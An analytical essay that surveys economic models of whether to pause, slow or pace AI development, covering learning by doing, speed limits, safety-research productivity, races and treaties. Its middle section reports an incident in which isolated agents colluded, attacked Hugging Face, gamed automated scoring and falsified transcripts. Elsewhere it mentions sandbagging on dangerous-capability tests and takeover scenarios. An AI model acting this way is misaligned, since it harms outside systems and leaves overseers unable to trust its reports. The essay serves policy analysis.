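Learning by doing favors speed most strongly when people can stop using AI later. Even someone who puts the danger at 30%, well above the usual break-even probability of 20%, should then use AI everywhere to find out whether it is dangerous. If use is permanent, the effect depends on what people would have done without the prospect of learning. Someone who puts the danger at 15% would have used AI everywhere and should instead hold back a little, while someone who puts it at 22% would have avoided AI and should instead try it in part of the economy.

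Gans has good reasons to think that some harms appear only in use. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory, but less well when people change their behavior in response to what is being tested. Generative AI may discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them new ways to learn, which a short trial would probably miss. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a trial but change how people behave once millions use it.

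Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Even when use is permanent in his model, people survive the first period and can decide how much further to go, so the model does not cover a disaster that leaves nobody able to decide anything. He also sets aside the worry that AI will concentrate power in a few hands, because he doubts that either trials or wider use would teach people much about it.

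Gans's model has a single decision-maker, but in reality one country can wait and learn from what happens in another that uses AI. Gans points out that each country then has too little reason to experiment, because the others can learn from its experiments without running their own. A worldwide pause would end this kind of learning, which remains possible when one country pauses alone.

In a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that AI's unintended effects will probably be hard to reverse. He recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find the harms while they can still limit them.

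### Testing before release

Sam Altman has said that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes this remark and examines a more careful version, in which a developer first releases AI to a limited number of users.

In their model, the chance of learning something useful rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that. If the chance is proportional to the square root of the number of users, for example, a test with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50% chance of revealing something useful. People can therefore learn a lot from a small test that exposes few users to harm. The best policy is to release AI to everyone if the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise to test it first.

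When the paper was first presented, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos model, which it released only to a restricted group under the name Project Glasswing.

Guerreiro and colleagues doubt that taxes would persuade every developer to test enough. A developer who is more optimistic than the regulator will expect to owe little under a tax on actual damage, and so will release too much. A tax on expected damage could correct for this, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, and developers would pretend to be worried to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a two-stage approval process. The regulator first either allows general release or requires a test, then uses the test results to decide whether the product can go on sale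 or must be withdrawn.

This process works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe, but only if a limited release can be undone. Guerreiro and colleagues treat permanent release as a special case in which only the first period matters, so a test has no value. The test also has to resemble general use. A few thousand careful testers may never try what a criminal would, and a test that small can't show how a school system changes when every student has the product.

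### A limit on speed

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of speed limits, people learn both by waiting and by using the technology. A firm chooses the scale of its technology in each period and can never reduce it. Some things can be learned only by both scaling up and waiting, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a technology for years.

The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It also takes more risks than society would want, because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will find out, or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

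Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on the technology's scale in each period. Below the ceiling, the firm is free to act as it chooses and pays nothing. The regulator sets the ceiling at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. It can later raise the ceiling after good news or leave it unchanged after bad news.

According to Theorem 1, no policy guarantees society a better worst-case result than a speed limit, across everything the firm might know and all the preferences it might have. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than if it controlled the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. A speed limit always achieves at least as much, because anything extra the firm knows can only help. A firm that goes right up to the limit does what the regulator would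 have done. If it stays below the limit, it has found a reason to hold back, and society should welcome that restraint because the firm is more willing to gamble than society is.

In Theorem 2, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Other policies with the same ceiling can match the guarantee, and some of them pay the firm to move toward the ceiling. The regulator would later want to cancel those payments, because they would keep a firm going after it had received bad news.

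The worst case in these theorems is taken over what the firm knows and wants, not over how harmful AI is. The regulator starts with a single probability that the technology is good, and the ceiling depends on it. Suppose the values in the running example rise in proportion to the scale, and the regulator expects to learn nothing. A regulator who thinks AI has a 10% chance of being dangerous should let the firm scale up fully at once, and one who thinks the chance is 30% should not let it start. Both policies satisfy Theorem 1, so the theorem doesn't show that caution is right whatever one believes about AI. A regulator who can only place the chance between 1% and 30% would first need some rule for choosing under ambiguity.

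### Why a tax can fail

An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why a hard limit is needed. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that learns as it scales up, and find that a fixed fee combined with a hard quota on total scale gives the best guarantee. The firm pays nothing extra for each step before the quota, so the policy doesn't distort its decision to stop when it gets bad news.

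A tax on each unit of scale can do far worse. Suppose each unit earns the firm 1 if the technology is good and costs it 1 if it is harmful. Society gains and loses the same amounts, except that a harmful technology does extra damage equal to a tenth of the square of its scale.

A firm that is 60% sure the technology is good expects to earn 0.2 on every unit, so it keeps expanding. Society would want it to stop at a scale of 2.5. At a scale of 100, society expects to lose 380, and the loss keeps growing with scale. A tax of 0.1 per unit wouldn't stop the firm, but a tax of 0.3 would. If the firm became 70% sure, even the higher tax wouldn't stop it. At a scale of 100, society would then expect to lose 260 and collect only 30 in tax, and the loss would again grow with scale.

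Koh and Sanguanmoo call the firm's state of mind weak optimism, meaning that it is confident enough to continue when society, with the same belief, would want to stop. This can easily happen if the harms of a technology are rare and extreme. Each step without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, and a firm that bears only part of the loss doesn't need much confidence. (A tax that rose steeply enough with scale would also prevent the worst outcomes.)

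The regulator in Acemoglu and Lensman's model also becomes more optimistic as years pass without a disaster, and rightly lets more industries adopt the technology. But unlike the firm, the regulator counts all of the damage. So even when a year without a disaster is good news for everyone, it can be a poor reason to let the firm decide.

The hard quota permanently caps how far the firm can develop the technology, unless the regulator learns something as the technology advances. The later speed limit also accounts for what people learn by waiting, so the cap can rise even while the firm makes no progress.

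### What people have learned since 2023

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 letter's call for a pause "seems premature" because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers.

The absence of harm since 2023 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Someone who put the risk at 10% that year already thought there was a 90% chance that things would go well. How much three good years should reassure people depends on whether dangerous AI would have caused visible harm by now.

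Suppose someone initially put the probability that AI is dangerous at 20%. If dangerous AI had a 50% chance of causing serious harm at the capability levels reached so far, the absence of harm lowers her estimate to about 11%, and proceeding is worth +44 in the running example. If the chance was only 5%, because the danger comes from much more capable systems, her estimate falls to about 19%, and proceeding is worth +4. Three years without serious harm are therefore much stronger evidence against the view that disasters would come early than against the view that they would come late.

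Their other point, that scaling has taught people a lot, is stronger. The clearest example came a month after they wrote, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

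They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to cheat the automated scoring. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside the scope of their assignments.

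If AI development had paused in 2023, researchers could have studied GPT-4 for years without seeing a thousand far more capable agents organize themselves. On this point, experience supports Gans's assumption that some harms appear only when people run the technology.

But the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, and one of the models had not been released. OpenAI learned the lesson by building and testing the models, so the episode gives little support to the view that companies must sell AI widely to find out what is wrong with it. OpenAI would still have learned the same lesson if it had delayed release, but not if it had halted frontier training.

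The lesson also caused more harm than it needed to. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and its systems suffered a real attack. If the agents had been properly isolated, OpenAI might have seen them start to cooperate without anyone outside being harmed. A supporter of learning by doing can fairly answer that nobody knew how the isolation would fail until it did, but that is reassuring only as long as the failures are small enough to survive.

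People also needed time to understand what had happened. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions. A month later, METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring worked. This finding changes the remedy, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the main motive.

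Even then, the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Learning by using AI also requires waiting, because people need time to understand the evidence an incident provides. If a company trains its next generation of models before anyone has understood the incident, the lessons come too late to help with that generation. This supports a speed limit on AI development that rises only after investigators have finished, which might mean a delay of a few months. It is a weaker argument for a long pause, because people can learn only a limited amount from one incident.

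Companies also decide how much everyone else learns. OpenAI invited the investigators in, shared more than a thousand transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that a critical report might discourage other companies from doing the same and that this affected its judgment during drafting, but it stood by its conclusions. It now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, the firm knows more than the regulator, and a regulator who learns little from the firm's experience has less reason to raise the ceiling.

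### Which dangers give a warning

People can learn from small failures how to handle a large one if a milder version of the danger comes first, somebody notices it, and the remedy still works at a larger scale. Fraud and ordinary cyberattacks mostly meet these conditions because they range from minor to severe. A permanent takeover by AI might not, since people would have no chance to apply what they learned from the first complete one.

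In the running example, let *s* be the chance that people who proceed discover a danger in time and return to 0. Someone who would otherwise proceed should then pause first if

*p* × *q* × (1 − *s*) > 2.5%.

A danger favors a pause only if the pause would reveal it and people who proceeded would discover it too late. If *p* is 10%, *q* × (1 − *s*) has to be above 25%. The figures below are made up, but they show how much the answer depends on the kind of danger.

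| Kind of danger | Chance that a pause reveals it (*q*) | Chance of finding it in time by proceeding (*s*) | *q* × (1 − *s*) | Better choice at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual harm to students' learning | 10% | 90% | 1% | Proceed |
| Takeover, with signs that researchers can find in today's models | 40% | 10% | 36% | Pause |
| Takeover, with no signs beforehand | 5% | 5% | 5% | Proceed |

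In the last row, proceeding is better only because *p* is low. Someone who put the danger at 50% should stop for good, and a pause would again be a waste because she would learn almost nothing from it. Learning is therefore a reason to pause only for dangers that people can study in advance but would otherwise discover too late.

The Hugging Face attack is evidence for both sides. It shows that AI agents will attack outside systems without being asked, which is a reason to raise *p*, and that people can discover such behavior before it becomes a catastrophe, which is a reason to raise *s*. Suppose the attack led someone thinking about takeover to raise *p* from 10% to 15% and *s* from 10% to 40%. With *q* at 40%, the left side of the inequality stays at 3.6%, and the value of proceeding falls only from 54 to 49. Her choice between pausing and proceeding stays the same, even though she has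 learned a great deal about AI.

Someone else could reasonably raise *p* by much more than *s*. The attack came from agents trying to pass a test, and their activity left a long record. A system trying to take control might leave much less evidence. The agents at OpenAI had already looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful small-scale falsification.

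If AI systems get better at concealing their failures, small failures will become harder to see even if they remain as common as before. The regulators in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's model rightly become more optimistic when they see no harm, because AI in those models does nothing to conceal it. Where AI can conceal its failures, a year without visible harm should lower people's estimate of the danger only to the extent that they have independent reason to think they would have noticed a failure.

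## What a pause buys when safety progress and rivals are uncertain

Besides revealing whether AI is dangerous, a pause could give researchers time to make it safer, and most of the proposals from 2026 rely on that. In the running example, suppose a pause cuts the probability of danger by a fraction *f*, from *p* to *p*(1 − *f*). Pausing and then proceeding is worth 90 − 500*p*(1 − *f*), which beats proceeding at once if *p* × *f* is above 2%. At *p* = 10%, the pause has to cut the probability of danger by more than a fifth.

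Someone who put the danger at 40% would rather stop permanently than proceed. But if safety research during a pause removed more than 55% of that danger, AI would become worth building, so she would have a reason to pause instead.

If *p* is 10% and *f* could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, pausing is worth between 40 and 70. Proceeding is worth 50, so either option could be better.

### Plans for using the time

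In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, so studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, and they used that time to advance alignment.

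His plan begins with independent evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic accepted without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the speed of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. The speed limits that Amodei backed in November are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building its successors.

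*AI 2040*, a scenario by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that he thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, and that the economy might double every year even during the slowdown.

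The group considered and rejected a complete and permanent pause. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 gives two reasons: the pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment in world politics, and the longer it lasted, the more likely somebody would be to build superintelligence in secret.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options for the US alone, with example numbers. In the table, "compute" means computing power.

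| Option | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Halt improvements to frontier models for a time | All compute serves customers | Companies may stockpile data for later training |
| Set minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak |
| Allow only older models to do AI research | Models at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
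| Cap the danger from each company | 1% existential risk a month | Assessors may be wrong, and companies will press them |

The group regards the halt as a stopgap and the cap as the best option if regulators implement it well. A cap slows companies only when slowing reduces the danger, and it rewards them for choosing safer designs. It also permits an enormous risk. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

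### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

People who want to pace AI want less danger without too much delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks when a regulator can promise both less danger and a limited delay. Its model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

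A laboratory divides its compute among three uses. At full speed, 45% serves customers, 50% goes to capability research and 5% goes to safety research, while the total doubles every six months. Capability research makes the models stronger, and stronger models speed up that research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects every later model. The danger, meaning the monthly rate at which people would irreversibly lose control of AI, is

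[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*),

where *F* is the capability of the best model, *h* is the state hazard of running it, and *k* is the step hazard of each advance. Adding 0.69 to *S* cuts the danger in half.

The regulator makes two promises. The danger will never exceed about 4.9% a month for three companies together, and no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The deadline stands for the lead over a rival. The arithmetic then goes as follows:

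- Without safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap.
- Bringing it under the cap takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57.
- With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months.
- It has 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

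If safety research is only *a* times as productive as assumed, the laboratory needs at least 17.2/*a* months instead of 17.2. This fits within 30 months only if *a* is at least 0.57. Below that level, no rule can satisfy both promises.

The result depends much more on how productive the research is than on how large the danger is. The table keeps everything else in the scenario fixed.

| Final danger compared with the cap | Halvings needed | Shortest time at the assumed productivity | Lowest productivity that could work |
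|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 times | 2.5 | 7.4 months | 0.25 |
| 57 times | 5.8 | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| 570 times | 9.2 | 27 months | 0.90 |

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, because a laboratory that put all its compute into safety would never develop anything. Gan therefore looks for a policy that works. In it, the laboratory first spends 12 months on safety research alone. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest goes to safety research until the end of the period.

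This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At exactly 0.69, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, whereas proceeding at full speed leaves a 75% risk at the assumed productivity. Customers get nothing from AI services until month 30, so they lose all of the services' value over the first two years and 13% over five years. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether any policy would keep both promises.

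These inputs are all estimates or assumptions. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the year of permissible delay, and a guess that capping the danger could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan then assumed that this reduction was equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger (the "assumed productivity"). Other estimates of the danger that Gan cites are much lower. A group of forecasters gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had medians of 5% to 10%.

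### Why complete ignorance supports no guarantee

A regulator who knows nothing about safety research can't rule out that the research has close to zero productivity. At half the assumed productivity, the laboratory would need at least 34 months to meet the cap. At a tenth, it would need more than 14 years, and if the research achieves nothing, it would never meet the cap. So the regulator can't promise to limit both danger and delay without evidence for a lower bound on productivity, even if the average estimate is high.

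A pause can still be worthwhile without a guarantee that it will keep the danger below the cap. At the assumed productivity, a year of ordinary safety research removes about 64% of later danger. In the running example with *p* = 10%, the pause needs to remove only a fifth of later danger to be worthwhile. That requires a productivity of about 0.22 if we ignore the danger from existing models during the wait. So someone who thinks productivity is probably around 0.4 could favor a year's pause while admitting that it might not keep the danger below the cap.

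If safety research is less productive than assumed, a cap on danger leads to a longer delay. In Gan's simulations, a cap that requires 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity requires 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. With fixed shares of compute or a pause of fixed length, the dates stay the same but the danger increases. A government should therefore prefer fixed dates if it mainly fears a rival, and a cap if it mainly fears its own AI.

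If safety research achieves nothing at all, some ways of slowing down are worse than full speed:

| Policy | Change in the 75% risk if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | Up 5.4 percentage points |
| Older models for AI research | Up 16.8 points |
| 12-month pause at the start | Down 4.7 points |
| More safety research at customers' expense, with no slowdown | No change |

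Slowing down raises the risk in the first two rows because people spend longer with dangerous models without learning anything. The pause in the third row helps because compute keeps growing during it, so the laboratory then rushes through the most dangerous period. Gan assumes that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes advances more dangerous, which seems likely, the pause could have no benefit or even raise the risk. Bostrom lists this buildup of unused compute among the ways a pause can backfire.

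Amodei claims that researchers can now learn much more from models than they could in 2023. If he is right, the lower range of productivities is less plausible than it was, and the case for delay is stronger. But he heads a company that does this research, and his claim doesn't address how much the learning would reduce the danger. Researchers could learn a great deal about why models deceive people and still not know how to prevent it.

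*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a pause could still help if better AI does the safety research itself, because automated researchers also need time. Even if AI does nearly all the work, it has to finish making each generation safe before a company builds the next one.

### Early or late

Amodei's reason for not pausing in 2023 seems to apply again today. If this year's models are much better research subjects than those of 2023, next year's may be better still, which would be a reason to put off a pause until then. Bostrom's plan to develop a powerful system quickly and pause just before deploying it roughly follows that reasoning. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in the process, because the risk of going too fast is higher then and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance.

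Gan compares pauses of the same length at different dates. Research during a later pause is more productive if stronger models are better subjects, and its findings have less time to go out of date. But an earlier pause protects more of the development that follows, and late in the process the existing model is powerful enough to be dangerous even if development stops.

Suppose a 12-month pause stops capability research and gives its compute to safety research. If safety research stays equally productive throughout and its findings never go out of date, pausing immediately is best and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing immediately is still best if the research becomes three times as productive by the end. A long wait is better only if the findings also lose half their value along the way. In that case, the best time to start is just after month nine, which leaves a risk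 of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

| | Pause at once | Pause after about nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Research equally productive, findings keep their value | 15% | 24% |
| Research becomes more productive, findings lose value | 30% | 27% |

The 24% follows from Gan's formula. Someone who doesn't know which row is true risks nine percentage points by waiting and three by pausing immediately, so this uncertainty favors an early start. The advantage holds only within the 18 months the model covers, which may not have begun. AI Futures Project members' median estimates for full automation of software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. All of them would slow down aggressively at that point, but some think doing so today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good.

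Bostrom's late pause depends on a company being able to safely keep a very powerful system while studying it. In Gan's scenario, a pause near month 17 of the 18 does more harm than good even if the research goes well. This objection holds only if a finished system can do harm before its developers deploy it. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that it can, since one of the models involved had not been released.

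### One developer pauses

Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline, but a real rival reacts. Economists and philosophers have built several models of races in which rivals react to each other. Gan mentions *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, and an older model whose mathematics is simple enough to follow in full.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams that each choose a level of safety from 0, where disaster is certain, to 1, where there is no danger. Every unit of safety slows a team down as much as losing a unit of capability, and the fastest team builds the AI. Hostility, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford a safety level of

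lead / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5 and the teams are completely hostile. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If it pauses alone and its lead shrinks to 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2 when it resumes, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A pause by one developer therefore makes the rest of the race riskier, unless safety research during the pause reduces how much caution slows a developer down. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger in this model rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because teams that know they are in a close race take fewer precautions.

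*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes into speed and the risk rises. With few enough firms, each expects to gain from building the AI, but beyond a critical number, they race even though building it has a negative expected value.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two developers, AI has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a disaster hits both whoever causes it. The benefits go to whichever finishes first, and if both build, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what one developer can expect.

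| | The other stops | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −120 |
| Build | −50 | −85 |

Each developer wants to stop if the other will, and to build otherwise. Both would be better off if both stopped, which is why *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest and that states should seek cooperation. But a developer should stop only if it thinks the other is more than about 41% likely to stop too.

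A developer will stop if it plans for the worst about AI, but will build if it plans for the worst about its rival. The incentive to race also depends on how much danger a second competitor adds. If joining the race raised the chance of danger from 30% to 40%, building would be worth −130, and even a developer sure that its rival would build should stay out.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* presents the same problem as a puzzle about option value. Under the standard theory, investors wait when the future is very uncertain, yet the US and China are speeding up their investment in AI despite acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this with a game in which each side gains by moving before the other, so keeping an option open is worth little if a rival can take it.

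### How long a lead lasts

The value to a country of pausing alone depends on its lead and on what its rival would do with the technology. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted, because Chinese companies rely on American models and methods. If China came close, the US could resume development.

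The group adds that a race might not preserve the US lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. If companies improved their security during a slowdown, the US might end up further ahead at the level of capability that matters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argues the US has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

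Suppose the leader's AI has a 10% chance of being dangerous and a pause would halve it. Suppose also that pausing gives a less careful rival a chance *g* of taking the lead, and that the rival's AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Pausing is then worth 65 − 75*g*, compared with 50 for proceeding, so pausing is better if *g* is below 20%. If the rival's AI would be only as dangerous as the leader's was before the pause, the threshold rises to 60%. Both thresholds would be much lower for anyone who thinks it would be terrible for the rival to win even with a safe AI.

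Uncertainty about how fast a rival is moving favors a short pause over a long one, while uncertainty about how careful the rival is favors going faster. Neither gives the US a reason to go as fast as it can from the start, because *g* is small for the first few months. It is still unclear whether a government would notice in time that it was losing its lead. That depends on how much it knows about laboratories that may be working in secret.

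### Everyone pauses

An agreement among all the leading developers removes the need to guard a lead, and the AI Futures Project expects it to buy years or even decades. Its main weakness is that if it ended suddenly, everyone could at once use the compute built up during the pause to race to superintelligence. Under *AI 2040*, software progress pauses in about 2030, but the stock of compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that it grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. That compute could also help make AI safer while the agreement holds.

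How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that, without one, a shortage of compute might have prevented any sudden leap in AI capabilities, and the risk of extinction might have been perhaps 10%. In that case, the plan could cause the leap it was meant to control.

Suppose an agreement would reduce the danger to 4% if it held, but would leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed it if it collapsed. Suppose also that somebody will proceed if there is no agreement.

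| Danger without a deal | Danger if the deal collapses | Highest acceptable chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 60% | 61% |

These figures are made up, but they show why people who agree that a treaty is fragile can disagree about signing it. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe has more to lose from a failed treaty than someone who already expects a disaster.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges the danger and proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's compute if the agreement fails. A treaty could also limit the growth of compute, which would leave less compute for a race but also less for safety research. If safety research needs a lot of compute to make progress, a freeze on chips makes the pause safer to end but less useful while it lasts.

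### Pausing only if a warning appears

Many people who are unsure about pausing now would agree to pause later if tests showed a serious danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers set clear risk thresholds beyond which they must halt, and that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. Setting thresholds in advance helps because people under commercial pressure are tempted to explain away bad results.

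A conditional pause, which begins only if a test warns of danger, avoids losing 10 units when AI looks safe, but its value depends on the test's accuracy. In the running example, suppose *p* is 10%, a pause has a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and the test wrongly flags one in five beneficial systems. If the test catches 80% of dangerous systems, a conditional pause is worth about 70, compared with 60 for pausing regardless and 50 for proceeding. If it catches only half of them, a conditional pause is worth about 59, slightly less than pausing regardless. The two kinds of pause are worth the same when the test catches about 53% of dangerous systems.

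Anyone who argues for waiting until there is a warning needs evidence that warnings will come. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might deliberately make their models do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, though it expects auditors to detect this. AI systems that falsify their own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did, would be harder to catch.

A clear warning might still not lead to a pause. Governments can change their minds, and by the time everyone agrees that AI has passed a milestone, companies may have passed the next one. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a few weeks of argument about whether a threshold applies could use up much of the time left to act. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting the threshold lower, though this causes more false alarms.

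Conditions for ending a pause are at least as hard to write. If development resumes only when safety research has succeeded, the pause may last forever if the research is unproductive, which is also when resuming is most dangerous. If development resumes on a fixed date, companies go ahead whether or not they have learned anything. Gan's two promises correspond to these two conditions. A government could combine them by setting a date on which it must decide again, though a rival that knows the date can plan around it.

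### Preparing and measuring

Several of these uncertainties favor an alternative to both pausing and proceeding as before. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate competently later. They deny that making AI safer always means slowing it down. Their approach suits someone who expects to learn soon whether AI is dangerous and believes that governments can then act quickly. It suits someone who expects a sudden leap much less well, because governments might not use their ability to regulate in time.

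The AI Futures Project would go further and try out moderate restrictions immediately, so that officials and auditors learn how to run them. Its members agree on this, though they disagree about aggressive slowing. The trial they value most would require companies to devote 5% to 20% of their compute to safety research and publish the results. Publication would make the rule easier to enforce, because a company that secretly used that compute to work on capabilities would have to share its findings with competitors.

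Some supporters of a delay would accept a shorter one in exchange for more openness. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that it could be worth losing several years of slowdown if outside experts could examine each company's systems in depth, because regulators would then make much better decisions in the time that remained.

Better measurement of safety research would also let a slowdown sacrifice less of AI's value. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out only productivities below 0.69 has to give up 13% of the value of AI services over five years to keep both promises. If the regulator could rule out everything below the assumed value, the smallest loss under the same kind of policy would be 4.1%, with seven and a half months of safety research at the start instead of 12. Researchers could begin to narrow the range now, for example by checking whether methods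 that made one generation of models safer still work on the next. If the methods fail, a year's pause will improve safety less than its supporters hope, and a government with a 12-month lead will have to give up either the cap or the deadline.
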